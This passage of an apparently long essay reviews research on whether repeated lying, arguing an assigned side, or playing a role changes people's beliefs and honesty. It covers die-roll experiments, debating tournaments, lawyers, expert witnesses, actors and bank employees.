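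Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), in *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, found no significant change in lying with repetition in any of three experiments, with 40, 46 and 66 people. In the first, participants rolled a die 90 times, and their average report fell slightly from 3.82 to 3.70. The published test implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.24 to almost exactly no change, so more than a tiny increase is unlikely. The second experiment compared a bonus that depended on all the rolls with one that depended on a single random roll, as in the jar study, and lying did not increase under either.

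Participants had to remember a string of letters during each roll, and in two of the three experiments longer strings made them more honest. Reis and colleagues suggest that mental interference may have built up over the session and hidden any increase in lying. They also note that few studies have tested how lying changes over time. They propose measuring how much people sweat while they lie, which would be a fairly simple way to check whether the emotional reaction fades.

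The longest study, *Tracing the lines of deceit* (Leisge, Heggenberger and colleagues, 2025), followed 137 students for four weeks. Five times a week, they traced a path through a narrow track and counted their own errors. Before each attempt, students publicly predicted their score. They won that many points if they reached it and nothing if they missed it. They did not know that two trained raters would later recount the errors. The study's stricter measure counted only unreported errors whose omission turned a failed attempt into a successful one.

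By that measure, cheating grew among students who took part from home, by about 0.11 errors per attempt, or about two errors over the 20 attempts. Nearly all the growth was among men. Cheating did not grow among students who sat together in a classroom, where others could see their sheets. This fits the idea that people lie more as they learn nobody is checking. But the researchers did not assign students to the two settings at random. The home group took part in 2021, during the pandemic, and the classroom group in 2023, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The students were also competing for a public award at the end, which could have made points seem more valuable as the weeks passed.

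By far the most data come from experiments on pairs. *Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments in which people could lie together for profit. In the most common task, one person rolls a die and reports the number to a partner, who then rolls and reports too. They earn money only if the reported numbers match, and higher matches usually pay more. Across 51,824 decisions by 2,716 people, lying increased as the task went on.

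People in these pairs also lied more when their partners lied. A player whose partner reports several sixes in a row learns that the partner is willing to lie and probably expects help. Lying may therefore have grown because the partners influenced each other, which can't happen when someone lies alone.

### Why the studies disagree

No single feature of the experiments explains why some found that lies grew with repetition and others did not. Lim and colleagues and Reis and colleagues both used die rolls, but only Lim and colleagues found growth, so the task alone doesn't explain the difference. The method of payment doesn't explain it either, because both teams used a single random roll to set the bonus in at least one experiment. But in most of the studies that found growth, something besides the number of previous lies also changed.

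| Experiments | Did lying grow? | What else changed along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues | Yes, for selfish lies | People could learn that nobody objected |
| Welsh and colleagues | More cheating after gradual temptation | The gradual group had more early chances to cheat |
| Köbis and colleagues | No, severe bribery was likelier without earlier steps | The gradual route required more than one corrupt act |
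| Reeck and Ariely | Some people ended up cheating constantly | People may have stopped looking at the dots |
| Lim and colleagues | Yes | People could learn that nobody checked |
| Reis and colleagues | No | The memory task may have caused growing interference |
| Leisge and colleagues | Yes at home, no in the classroom | The final award drew closer |
| Leib and colleagues | Yes, in pairs | Partners saw each other's reports |

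Reeck and Ariely describe a 2015 study by Daniel Effron and two colleagues in which people cheated more when they believed it was their last chance, apparently to avoid regretting a missed opportunity. So cheating could rise near the end of a session even if earlier lies had no effect.

Lying for gain often grows when people repeat the same task, nobody checks, and nothing draws attention to what they are doing. The evidence that each lie itself makes the next one easier is much weaker. Repeating the jar experiment with several hundred people could help test this, if some of them did the first 40 rounds under payoffs that reward honesty. If lying itself causes the growth, then once the payoffs start rewarding lies, those people should tell smaller lies at first than people who have been lying all along.

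It is also unclear whether the growth outlasts the task. In the jar study, by Reeck and Ariely's count, 72% of the 25 scanned people were lying continuously by the end of the block in which lies helped both them and their partner. Only 8% were doing so by the end of the block in which lies would have cost them money. Evidently they could still stop lying. But honesty earned them more in that block, so choosing it doesn't show that they were as honest as before.

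### Lies for oneself and lies for somebody else

None of these researchers asked people to lie. The closest case to a requested lie is one that helps only the partner, because the speaker gains nothing from it. People often told such lies in the second jar experiment, and the lies did not grow significantly. That result is more informative than the lack of significant growth in the first experiment, where lying for the partner cost the speaker money and people avoided it.

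Garrett and colleagues concluded that lies grow with repetition only when the liar also has something to gain. Lies that helped both the liar and someone else still grew, both in the first experiment and in the pairs that Leib and colleagues studied. If the growth depends on self-interest, a copywriter who praises a product on request should be at less risk than a seller who lies about it to close a deal. The case would be less clear for a copywriter who earns more for each exaggeration.

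The evidence for this contrast comes from only 25 people. Lies for the partner also tended to grow, by roughly a third of a standard deviation, and an experiment of that size would usually miss an effect so small. People may also have started at different levels, since their opening lies were clearly above zero when they lied for the partner but not when they lied for themselves, although the difference was not significant. Perhaps people feel free to do someone a favour from the start, but need a few rounds before they feel comfortable helping themselves. The researchers adjusted for the size of the opening lies, but this is a noisy measure of what people were comfortable with.

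The partner in the jar study supposedly believed the advice was honest, whereas someone who asks for a one-sided essay knows it is one-sided. The essay's writer therefore seems to have even less reason to feel bad than someone who lied for the partner's benefit, and so less bad feeling for repetition to reduce.

Lying on request might make people readier to lie for themselves later. Participants in the second jar experiment lied for the partner in some blocks and for themselves in others, in varying order. The article does not report whether people who had lied for the partner first lied more for themselves than people who had not. That comparison would be a start, but 25 people would be too few to settle the matter.

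## Debaters and lawyers who argue an assigned side

Competitive debaters and trial lawyers regularly argue for positions assigned to them, and judges reward them for doing it well. If arguing a side changes people, the change should be visible in these two groups. They have more practice and more at stake than a student who spends five minutes on an essay about tuition fees.

Working lawyers are hard to study for this purpose because they often choose their field of law, side, firm and clients, as Eigen and Listokin (2012) note in *Do Lawyers Really Believe Their Own Hype, and Should They?* A prosecutor may think most defendants are guilty because she has spent years arguing that they are, or she may have become a prosecutor because she already thought so. Random assignment separates these explanations. If debaters draw their sides at random, the people on each side start with the same views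 on average, so a consistent difference between them afterwards must come from the side they drew.

Researchers can detect this bias without knowing the right answer, because when people on opposite sides consistently give different odds on the same event, at least one side must be wrong. Debating also has an advantage over laboratory experiments. Debaters know their side was assigned at random, while a student whom a psychologist asks to defend a policy might suspect that the policy has some merit.

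### Four debating tournaments

*Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) reports experiments at four international debating tournaments, two held in person in 2019 and two online during the pandemic. The 473 debaters came from 58 countries and averaged more than two years' experience. In each round, the organisers announced a motion and randomly assigned two teams to argue for it (the proposition) and two against it (the opposition). Debaters then had 15 minutes to prepare, without researching the topic, for a debate of about an hour. They filled in one survey just before the debate and another just after, before they learned who had won.

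In the surveys, debaters estimated how likely it was that a factual statement was true, when its truth would help one side. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that more than 35% of British people in a 2018 poll saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area. Debaters also estimated the chance that the proposition would win at least half of the debates on the same motion in other rooms. Their own skill could not affect those debates, so this estimate measured their confidence in the case itself. Finally, they divided up to €10 of the researchers' money between a neutral charity and one whose cause matched one side of the motion.

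Debaters had a better chance of winning a prize if they answered the factual and confidence questions more accurately. A debater who said a statement was 70% likely to be true had a 91% chance of the prize if it was true and a 51% chance if it was false. Under this rule, people do best on average by reporting exactly what they believe.

Before the tournament, debaters who would later argue for a motion and those who would argue against it held the same factual beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two groups' average beliefs differed.

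| Measure | Gap between the sides before the debate | Gap after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0 to 100) | 7.2 points | 5.1 points |
| Confidence, all tournaments (0 to 100) | 5.9 points | Not measured |
| Confidence, online tournaments only | 6.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Donations (nine steps) | 0.10 steps | 0.20 steps |

All of these gaps were statistically significant except the donation gap before the debate. In standard deviations, the gaps before the debate were 0.26 for factual beliefs, 0.23 for confidence and 0.05 for donations. The side debaters drew affected their factual beliefs more than their own politics did. Debaters whose left- or right-wing views matched the motion were only 4.6 points more inclined to believe the facts that favoured it.

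An hour of listening to the other side did not clearly narrow or widen any of the gaps. The debaters did take in opposing arguments, since those at the online tournaments could name 3.5 of them afterwards, up from 2.8. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. The researchers calculated that even if the debate had halved the gap in factual beliefs, they would have had only about a four in five chance of detecting the effect.

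The gap in factual beliefs also lasted at least overnight. In a final survey on the second day of the online tournaments, after debaters had argued at least one unrelated motion, the gap was still about 80% as large as it had been just after the debates.

### How far each debater moved

Every debater in these experiments had a side to argue, so the gaps measure the distance between the two sides, not how far either moved from a neutral position. If both sides moved equally, a typical debater's factual beliefs shifted by only about 3.6 points out of 100. Under the same assumption, the debaters moved about 0.13 standard deviations from neutral, compared with 0.31 for the essay on tuition fees, which was measured against a neutral essay. The comparison is imperfect because a belief about a poll result differs from an opinion on fees.

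The adjudicators at the online tournaments are a rough neutral comparison group, because they knew the motions and answered the same factual questions but had no side to defend. On a scale where higher numbers favour the proposition, they averaged 54.6, between the two groups of debaters at 51.5 and 60.5. This suggests that both groups of debaters shifted toward their assigned sides. But the adjudicators were not randomly assigned to their role, and they may have known more than the debaters to begin with.

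Schwardmann and colleagues also compared their results with seven laboratory studies in which people tried to persuade or negotiate with someone. The average effect was 0.87 standard deviations in the laboratory and 0.18 across the three measures at the tournaments, about a fifth as large. Leaving out the donations, which barely moved, would raise the ratio to a little over a quarter. The researchers suggest that laboratory teams pick topics on which people are easy to sway, and that journals favour large effects. Topics did matter at the tournaments, where the gap in factual beliefs was 0.83 standard deviations on a motion about hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, but close to zero or slightly reversed on some other motions.

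One likely cause is that people think harder about their own side. After preparing, debaters could name almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the gap in factual beliefs and 44% of the gap in confidence. Those estimates assume that nothing else explains why debaters with more arguments for their side also believed in it more. Still, they fit the self-persuasion account of the essay experiments. *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence* (Brenner, Koehler and Tversky, 1996) reports a consistent result among people who didn't have to argue. Some participants read only one side's arguments in a legal dispute, then predicted how many jurors would favour the plaintiff. Their predictions leaned toward the side they had read, and they were more confident but generally less accurate than people who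 had read both. This suggests that people don't allow enough for arguments they haven't heard, and a debater who spends 15 minutes building one case has mostly considered arguments for that side.

### Did the debaters believe their answers?

A debater might rate her case highly out of loyalty to her team even though she still believes it is weak. To make such misreporting more expensive, the researchers randomly varied the prize at the online tournaments between €5 and €50. The gap in factual beliefs was 7.5 points with the €5 prize and 8.1 with the €50 prize. The gap in confidence fell from 9.0 points to 5.0, but this drop was not statistically significant.

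According to the published summary, the effects are robust to a tenfold increase in incentives, which is fair for factual beliefs. For confidence, the results are compatible with both no change in the gap and its disappearance, so some of the gap may have been bravado.

However, even the large prize gave debaters little reason to avoid small exaggerations. Under the payment rule, the expected loss from a misreport grows with the square of its size. A debater who shifts her answer 4 points from her honest one lowers her chance of the prize by 0.16 percentage points, which costs her on average less than 1 cent when the prize is €5 and 8 cents when it is €50. A 20-point shift would cost €2 with the large prize. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence against large, deliberate misreporting but hardly tests whether many debaters shifted their answers slightly.

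Other results suggest that most of the shift was sincere. Debaters reported a more balanced set of arguments after the debate than before, which would be surprising if they were refusing to concede anything. Fewer than one in five guessed what the researchers were looking for, and the results did not depend on those who did.

### Passing as a believer

In an ordinary debate, everyone knows that the speakers were assigned their sides. The experiment in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025) was closer to deception. It randomly assigned 203 students at an American university to defend either their own view or the opposite one on divisive policies, such as abortion law. Some debated another student in an anonymous chat, and others only wrote a statement. Judges decided who had argued better and who was pretending. To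 win, and earn a large part of their pay, students had to make the better argument and also convince the judges that they believed it.

The judges knew some people were pretending, so the task was more like bluffing at poker than lying to a friend. But the students were still trying to make the judges believe something false about themselves, and they had a reason to do it well.

Immediately afterwards, students who had written for the opposite side had moved 0.91 toward it, and those who had debated for it had moved 0.61. (The paper's abstract calls these figures standard deviations and gives 0.51 for the debaters, without explaining the discrepancy.) Part of this movement was probably not caused by switching sides, because students who debated for their own view also moved 0.19 toward the other one. Subtracting the movement of students who argued their own view leaves an effect of 0.78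 for writing and 0.42 for debating.

Two to six weeks later, the effect of writing was still 0.78, but the effect of debating had fallen to 0.22 and was no longer statistically significant. Such follow-ups are rare in this field, and this one suggests that a change of mind after arguing the other side can last for weeks. It is weak evidence on whether writing works better than debating, because only 52 students wrote, and the researchers ran the writing sessions after the debates instead of randomly assigning students to one or the other.

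Convincing performers did not change their minds more than unconvincing ones. Right after the debate, debaters whom the judges considered both authentic and better at arguing had changed their minds somewhat less than others in the same condition. People can apparently seem to believe a position without coming to believe it. Gamba and colleagues did not test whether anyone became more willing to deceive people outside the game.

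### Learning one's side before reading the case

Lawyers usually know whom they represent before they read the case file. In 1995, Linda Babcock and three colleagues tested whether this order matters. Pairs of people read about a fictional lawsuit in which they would represent opposing parties. Some learned their side before reading and others only afterwards. Everyone then said what settlement would be fair and predicted what a judge would award.

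Learning their side before reading the case file widened the gap between the two parties by about $26,000 on what would be fair and about $25,500 on what the judge would do (1.09 and 0.93 standard deviations), according to figures that Schwardmann and colleagues tabulate. A replication published in 2019 found smaller effects of 0.65 and 0.39 standard deviations. People who learned their side before reading and those who learned it afterward had the same file and the same interests when they answered, so the bias must have come largely from how people read the evidence once they knew their side.

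Babcock's participants played the parties to the lawsuit, not their lawyers, who might be more detached. Eigen and Listokin studied students who had taken part in moot courts, or practice appeals, at four American law schools. These students had typically spent over 30 hours on their case, and at three of the schools their sides were effectively random, as far as the researchers knew. The students overwhelmingly thought the law favoured the side they had represented.

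In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) found the same bias after less than an hour. Over six semesters, 391 students in his business law classes worked in groups of three to act out a Supreme Court argument about insider trading. One student spoke for the government, one spoke for the defendant, and one acted as a neutral judge. They then predicted anonymously who would win the real case. Half of the students who had spoken for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 40% of the judges and 20% of those who had spoken for the defendant.

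The judges had no side to argue, so they provide the neutral group that the tournaments lacked. The judges' 40% was close to the midpoint between the advocates, which fits both sides leaning toward their clients, though there were too few students to establish this. In one semester, students learned their role five days ahead instead of in class, and the gap was about the same size. Spamann points out that the 30-point gap could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased, so it doesn't show that everybody leaned a little.

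It is unclear whether this bias helps an advocate. Eigen and Listokin found that writing instructors rated overconfident moot-court students lower. At the debating tournaments, speakers whose prior beliefs matched their assigned side scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Perhaps conviction makes a speech more persuasive but also makes it harder for the speaker to see the best objection.

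### Before making any argument

In *The automatic influence of advocacy on lawyers and novices*, Melnikoff and Strohminger (2020) tested whether people come to favour a side without arguing for it. By "automatic" they mean that people cannot stop the bias by choosing to be fair. Across ten experiments with 3,104 people, they found that merely having a reason to advocate for someone changed participants' beliefs about that person's character, guilt and deserved punishment.

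Two of the experiments involved 200 practising lawyers each. The lawyers imagined that either a chemical company or its former employee, Harrison, had hired them in a dispute over trade secrets. Before doing any work on the case, they read about good and bad things Harrison had done and rated how far each reflected his "true self". Harrison's lawyers thought his good deeds reflected his true self more than his bad ones did (6.93 compared with 5.93), while the company's lawyers thought his bad deeds reflected it more (6.64 compared with 6.17). The effect size for the imagined client, calculated from the published test, is about d = 0.67.

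In the other experiment, the lawyers could enter a draw for $200 by correctly guessing whether Harrison had stolen the secrets. The client's effect on their ratings was smaller, with a d of about 0.42, but still significant. The draw rewarded a correct verdict, so it gave the lawyers only an indirect reason to rate Harrison's character carefully. The ratings were also deliberate answers to direct questions, so they show that lawyers with an imaginary client judge people differently, but they don't measure reactions too fast for the lawyers to notice.

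The results complicate the simplest version of self-persuasion, in which people convince themselves by thinking up arguments, because the lawyers had hardly begun to do that. But those in the first experiment had written about what they would find fulfilling in working for their client, and anyone told to imagine defending someone may immediately start looking for good in them.

### Whether training and experience help

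Many lawyers believe that their training lets them argue a case without coming to believe it. The tournament data give this some support. The gap in factual beliefs was 10.0 points among debaters with less experience than the median and 4.1 points among more experienced debaters. Debaters who had often reached the later rounds of big tournaments showed a similar advantage. But experience made no difference to the gap in confidence, which was about 6 points in both groups. Experience also may not be what reduced the bias, since people who are less swayed by the side they argue might be more likely to stay in debating.

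Lawyers are hard to compare fairly with laypeople. In two of Melnikoff and Strohminger's experiments, laypeople also had to guess correctly whether an accused man was guilty, and the effects were about 0.7, judging from the published tests. The effect for the lawyers with the $200 draw was smaller, at 0.42, but the laypeople judged different cases and played a game as prosecutor or defender. Training may weaken the bias, but it evidently doesn't remove it.

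Knowing about the bias does not seem to be enough to prevent it either. The tournament adjudicators, mostly experienced debaters, predicted the gap in confidence almost exactly and overestimated the gap in factual beliefs by about a third. Debaters in general may be just as aware of the bias, yet they still show it. Spamann reminded a random half of his students in two semesters that they had been acting as advocates and that he now wanted a neutral opinion. The gap was 26 points among students who got the reminder and 31 among others who had learned their roles in class. So few students saw the reminder that the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

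A more demanding exercise, writing down the weaknesses of one's own case, may work better. In a 1997 study by Babcock and her colleagues, the bias disappeared when people did this before negotiating. This makes sense if the bias comes from thinking mainly about one side, because the exercise makes people consider the other. However, the participants were not lawyers, and the dispute was about facts rather than law.

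### Experts whose opinion is supposed to be their own

A lawyer's speech in court is a performative assertion, at least in theory, because everybody knows she speaks for a client. But when a psychologist testifies as an expert witness that a prisoner is likely to reoffend, the court takes this as her own professional judgment, whoever is paying her.

Records from real cases show that experts' opinions tend to favour the side that hired them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that these records can't show why, because lawyers may hire experts who already lean their way. In 2013 Daniel Murrie and his colleagues avoided this problem by leading forensic experts to believe they were working for either the prosecution or the defence. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports that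 the experts' scores for offenders differed depending on which side they thought had hired them, and that the difference was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which leaves more to the expert's judgment, than on a more standardised measure of the risk of reoffending.

Otzipka and Volbert's experiment suggests that bias toward the hiring side can affect an expert's reasoning without changing her conclusion. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany the file of a child abuse case and told each of them that they were working for the defence, for lawyers on the prosecution side, or for the court. The groups' ratings of the child's credibility did not differ significantly, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the child's statement than those working for the prosecution side. A structured method for comparing rival explanations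 did not significantly reduce this tendency. The sample was smaller than the researchers had planned, so they could have missed modest effects on the ratings. Other teams have had mixed success in producing the bias with a letter from the hiring side.

If these experts believe what they write, they are not lying. Their reports may still mislead a court more than a lawyer's speech does, because a jury knows to discount the speech.

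### Whether advocates become less honest

In 1768 the lawyer James Boswell asked Samuel Johnson whether feigning enthusiasm for a client might make a lawyer less honest, and whether lawyers might end up pretending among friends too. Johnson thought not. He said that a lawyer's enthusiasm is not really pretence, because everybody knows he is paid to show it, and that a lawyer will no more carry the habit into private life than an acrobat will go home walking on his hands.

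The dispute in legal ethics is mostly about one of Johnson's two claims, that advocacy isn't pretence. His defenders can point to the American Bar Association's model rules, which forbid lawyers to knowingly tell a court something false or to vouch personally for the justice of their client's cause. A lawyer who keeps to these rules presents arguments and leaves the court to judge them.

Critics answer that a speech can deceive without containing a false statement. A defence lawyer may know that a witness is telling the truth and still question her in a way that makes her seem confused. The philosopher Arthur Applbaum argued in *Ethics for Adversaries* (1999) that lawyers who try to make others believe what they themselves think false are deceiving them, even if they describe it as their role. This objection is stronger against lawyers than against debaters, because debate judges know that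 a debater is arguing an assigned side, while a juror may not realise that a lawyer doubts her own case.

Johnson's claim about the acrobat is a prediction about behaviour that the experiments described here did not test, because none of them gave advocates a private die roll or another chance to lie for their own gain. In the closest experiment, Melnikoff and Strohminger asked laypeople to judge someone else's cheating. Participants expected to earn money by campaigning either for or against another player, who had apparently claimed credit for some wrong answers in a quiz. Before campaigning, they could fine the player up to 5 cents for each dishonest claim. Those about to campaign for the player imposed an average fine of about 3 cents, compared with about 4.2 cents among those about to campaign against the player.

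Being on someone's side therefore made people more lenient toward that person's lies. A lawyer might likewise come to see her client's deceptions as minor. But excusing a client's lies is different from lying for oneself, and the participants stood to gain money if the player succeeded, so some may just have been favouring a partner.

Comparing lawyers with other professionals on a die-rolling test would not show whether advocacy makes people less honest either. People choose to become lawyers, and those who do may differ from doctors or engineers in income, personality and experience of rules before they argue their first case. If lawyers cheated more, advocacy might have made them dishonest, or dishonest people might be drawn to law. If they cheated less, fear of losing their licence could explain it. Testing first-year law students would avoid some of these problems, but they would still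 have chosen law.

Debating tournaments would allow a cleaner test, because the draw already assigns some people to argue against their own view and others to argue for it. Researchers would only need to ask debaters for their opinion of each motion in advance and add a private die roll after the debate. To measure the effect of years of practice, they would have to offer places in a debating programme at random and test everyone who applied.

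So far, the evidence supports only the conclusion that assigned advocates become somewhat more convinced of their side. This can do harm even if they remain honest. A lawyer who is advising her client, not arguing in court, may sincerely say that they will probably win. If her forecast is too hopeful, the client may turn down a good settlement.

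## Actors and others who play a part

Unlike a lawyer, who speaks for a client as herself, an actor speaks as somebody else, sometimes for months, and may try to feel what that person would feel. If speaking as another person changes the speaker, actors should be among the people most likely to show it.

### Roles that follow actors home

Researchers call it boundary blurring when an actor carries feelings or habits from a role into ordinary life. An acting teacher described a gentle, polite student who became rude and aggressive while playing an aggressive part (Medical Xpress, 2017). Six members of the Screen Actors Guild told an interviewer that their roles often affected their emotions and behaviour in daily life, and occasionally their romantic relationships. In 2018 Robb and colleagues interviewed twenty Australian actors, some of whom hoped to pick up traits they liked in a character.

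Interviews show what actors notice about themselves, but they are weak evidence about causes. Rehearsals are tiring, so a student who snaps at people may be short of sleep. A teacher who knows which part the student is playing may also read the character's traits into his behavior. Even if the part did make him ruder, that wouldn't show that it made him less honest.

*Acting and Personality-Change* (Hannah and colleagues, 1994) followed 14 student actors through a production. The students described themselves on a checklist of adjectives before rehearsals began, midway through rehearsals, during the run and a month after it ended. The researchers compared these self-descriptions with profiles of the characters. The self-descriptions did not resemble the characters at the start, but moved closer to them during rehearsals and performances.

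This is better evidence than an interview because it includes a measurement from before the role. But the study had only 14 participants, and all of them were in the production, so it can't show how much students' self-descriptions would have changed anyway. An actor who has spent weeks thinking about a jealous character may also think of the word "jealous" more easily when she fills in the checklist, without behaving more jealously.

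Actors have scored higher than other people on questionnaires about dissociation, a break in a person's ordinary sense of self, time or surroundings. Acting training may not be the reason, because people who dissociate easily may be drawn to acting, and some of the questions describe experiences that acting classes encourage, such as a fantasy that feels real.

Panero and Winner (2021), in *Rating the Acting Moment*, measured dissociation just before and just after a performance. They had 44 acting students and 43 other students perform the same monologue for a camera, which took just under three minutes on average. On a scale from 1 to 5, average dissociation rose by the same amount in both groups, from 1.92 to 2.08 among the acting students (d = 0.25) and from 1.82 to 1.98 among the others. The rise was statistically significant among the acting students and narrowly missed significance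 among the others. Panero and Winner took the acting students' rise to suggest that actors dissociate more than other people when they step into a role, but these results are no evidence that the groups differed.

Immersion did not seem to improve the acting either. Two raters scored the recordings, and the scores depended on a student's acting experience, not on how much dissociation, absorption or empathy the student reported. This fits the debating experiment in which the students who best passed as believers did not change their minds more than the others.

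### Answering as Romeo or Juliet

For *The neuroscience of Romeo and Juliet*, Brown, Cockett and Yuan (2019) scanned the brains of 15 young actors who had trained at a Canadian university in a style in which actors try to identify with the character. During each scan, the actors silently answered nine hypothetical questions, such as whether they would go to a party uninvited. They answered once as themselves, once for a close friend, once as themselves in a British accent, and once as Romeo or Juliet at the time of the balcony scene.

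When the actors answered in character, they showed less activity in parts of the front of the brain that are often active when people think about themselves. Brown and colleagues suggested that acting might involve a "loss of self". But using a British accent produced a similar, weaker drop, even though the researchers had told the actors to keep their own identity and give their own answers. The actors also had to invent Romeo's answers but already knew their own, which the researchers acknowledge could explain some of the results.

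Activity in the precuneus, a region further back in the brain, differed between acting and all three other conditions. The researchers linked this to the divided attention that acting teachers have long described, in which a performer is both herself and the character. If they are right, actors remain aware of themselves while they perform. This interpretation is speculative and rests on a first study of 15 people. The team did not test whether any effect persisted after the actors stopped playing Romeo or Juliet. Because the order of the scans was random, some actors answered as themselves after playing the part, but too few did so for a useful comparison.

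None of this research measured honesty, for example by paying actors according to a die roll that only they could see. Nor did it test whether trained actors lie more convincingly than other people. The psychology of acting seems to have no such tests. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which people spent a week learning to be Robin Miller and came to believe in Robin's childhood no more than the control group did. But that experiment tested belief rather than honesty, and it lasted a much shorter time than an acting career.

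### Ordinary people who imagine somebody else

People choose to become actors, just as they choose to become lawyers, so the effect of playing a part is easier to isolate when people are assigned one. The mildest version is to have them imagine how someone else would answer questions, as Meyer, Zhao and Tamir (2019) did in the eight studies reported in *Simulating Other People Changes the Self*.

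In one study, 180 people rated how well 60 traits, such as "charming" and "unreliable", described them. They then rated a friend similar to themselves on 20 of the traits and the newsreader Walter Cronkite on another 20, before rating themselves again on all 60. The average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of the friend shrank from 15.8 to 13.9 points, on what was apparently a 100-point slider. The gap with Cronkite shrank from 19.3 to 18.2.

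People's ratings of themselves change even when they have not thought about a friend. Self-ratings moved by an average of 5.2 points, in either direction, on traits people had also rated for the friend, and by 4.7 points on traits they had not rated for anyone else. Thinking about the friend therefore added only about half a point to the average movement, although it made ratings more likely to move toward the friend.

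Meyer and colleagues argue that people use what they know about themselves to predict someone else, and that details of the other person get mixed into that self-knowledge. One of their own results makes this less convincing. After 201 people had judged how clean and symmetrical the Empire State Building was, their ratings of their own physical traits moved about a point closer to their ratings of the building. People don't imagine being a building the way an actor imagines being a character, so perhaps those who have just put a slider at 70 tend to put it near 70 the next time.

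The researchers tested this possibility with 168 people, who rated how they had felt during various events. For half of the events, participants then imagined how another person would have felt, and for the other half they saw what was supposedly that person's own rating. The gap between the participants' ratings and the other person's shrank from 10.5 to 8.9 points for the events they imagined and grew from 10.5 to 11.5 for those where they only saw the rating.

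This comparison seems to rule out a mere pull toward the last number, though it could miss a small one. The researchers placed each supplied rating at random above or below the participant's first answer. Suppose someone first answers 60, and the supplied rating is either 50 or 70. If her second answer happens to be 75, it is 25 points from one and 5 from the other, an average of 15 instead of 10. Random changes like this can widen the average gap in this condition but can't narrow it, so they may have hidden a slight shift toward the supplied ratings.

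The shift was still there about a day later in two further experiments, with 136 and 256 people, though it was only 0.6 or 0.7 points. (The article appears to have swapped the before and after averages for the second experiment.) Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir (2022), in *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge*, found shifts in people's memories of their own experiences that lasted at least 48 hours. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original experiments, so their study is not an independent check.

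Changing how people see themselves could affect their honesty if it made lying feel more in character. Someone who spends an hour imagining a dishonest friend might then rate herself a point or two less honest. But these experiments measured how people described themselves, not how they behaved, and a shift of one point in a hundred seems unlikely to affect how they filled in an expense claim.

### Heroes, villains and chilli sauce

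Gunwoo Yoon and Patrick Vargas measured behaviour in experiments published in 2014. Students played a video game as a heroic or villainous character and then poured chocolate or chilli sauce for a stranger. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Virtual Avatars May Impact Real-World Behavior*, students who had played as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels, poured nearly twice as much chilli sauce as chocolate, and more chilli sauce than the other participants did. In a second experiment, with 125 students, playing a character affected behaviour more than watching someone else play it.

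Students said they identified only modestly with their characters, and no more with the heroes than with the villains. If the effect is real, a part can influence people without absorbing them. But pouring chilli sauce tests unkindness rather than lying, and students did it straight after the game, when they may still have been in a playful mood. A replication by another team is hard to find. The result rests on only two experiments and deserves the same caution as other striking findings of that period.

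### Bankers reminded of their job

A job also gives people a part to play, and researchers have directly measured honesty in this setting. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, asked some employees of a large international bank about their work and others about their leisure. The employees then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported how often they had won. Each win paid about $20, but only if the employee reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial.

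Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) ran nearly the same experiment at two other banks in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*. If everyone reports honestly, the average is 5 wins out of 10.

| Bank employees | Number of people | Average wins after questions about leisure | Average wins after questions about work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank | 128 | 5.16 | 5.82 |
| Asia Pacific bank | 620 | 5.30 | 5.40 |
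| Middle Eastern bank | 148 | 5.49 | 5.69 |

Cohn and colleagues concluded that the culture of banking undermines honesty. The same team had found that prison inmates cheated more at coin tossing after being reminded of their criminal past, according to Scientific American's *Banking Culture Primes People to Cheat*.

The comparison with other professions suggests that the unusual bankers were those who had been thinking about their leisure, because they were more honest than other professionals. In the original study, 133 people who worked outside banking reported 5.78 wins on average, and questions about their work made no significant difference. Bankers who had been thinking about work reported about as many wins as these other professionals.

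Neither of the two later banks showed a significant effect. Together, their employees reported 0.12 more wins in ten tosses after questions about work, with a 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages, of about 0.1 fewer wins to 0.4 more. That rules out an effect as large as the original 0.66 at those banks. But the original estimate was very imprecise, with an interval from almost zero to about 1.3, so the two studies don't clearly contradict each other. Their average, weighted by precision, is roughly 0.2 extra wins, which could still be chance.

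Rahwan and colleagues paid about $14 per win, less than the original study, and studied commercial banks rather than an investment bank. Only two of the 27 institutions they approached took part. *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2019) acknowledges that perhaps only banks confident in their culture agreed.

The reminder itself may have failed in the Middle East. To check whether people were thinking about work, the researchers asked them to complete words that could become banking terms. Given a five-letter word ending in "ock", 47 of the 71 people who had answered questions about work wrote "clock" and only two wrote "stock". At the much larger Asia Pacific bank, people produced more banking words after the questions about work, but their reports of coin tosses hardly changed.

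If the original effect was real, it shows that people can be less honest while they have a role in mind, not that the role has changed them permanently. The bankers who talked about their leisure had worked for an average of 12 years, and their reports were consistent with complete honesty. Long practice in the role had not made them noticeably dishonest outside it, but the group had only 67 people, so some cheating could have gone undetected, and honest people may have been more likely to join that bank.

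### Stepping out of the role

Costumes, the stage and the end of rehearsal separate an actor's part from ordinary life. Some actors also have a routine for leaving the role, such as changing clothes and using their own name again. These cues might limit carry-over by helping actors remember later that the angry words belonged to the character. They might also tie the character's habits to the theatre, much as bankers' work may have influenced their behaviour only when they were reminded of it.

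Most of the support for this comes from actors' own accounts. According to *Persona-mediated dissociation* (2026), a paper on how sex workers separate their work from their private selves, performance psychologists attribute the strain of acting mainly to trouble managing the boundary between self and role, including failure to disengage from the character afterwards. They regard this strain as normal and reversible.

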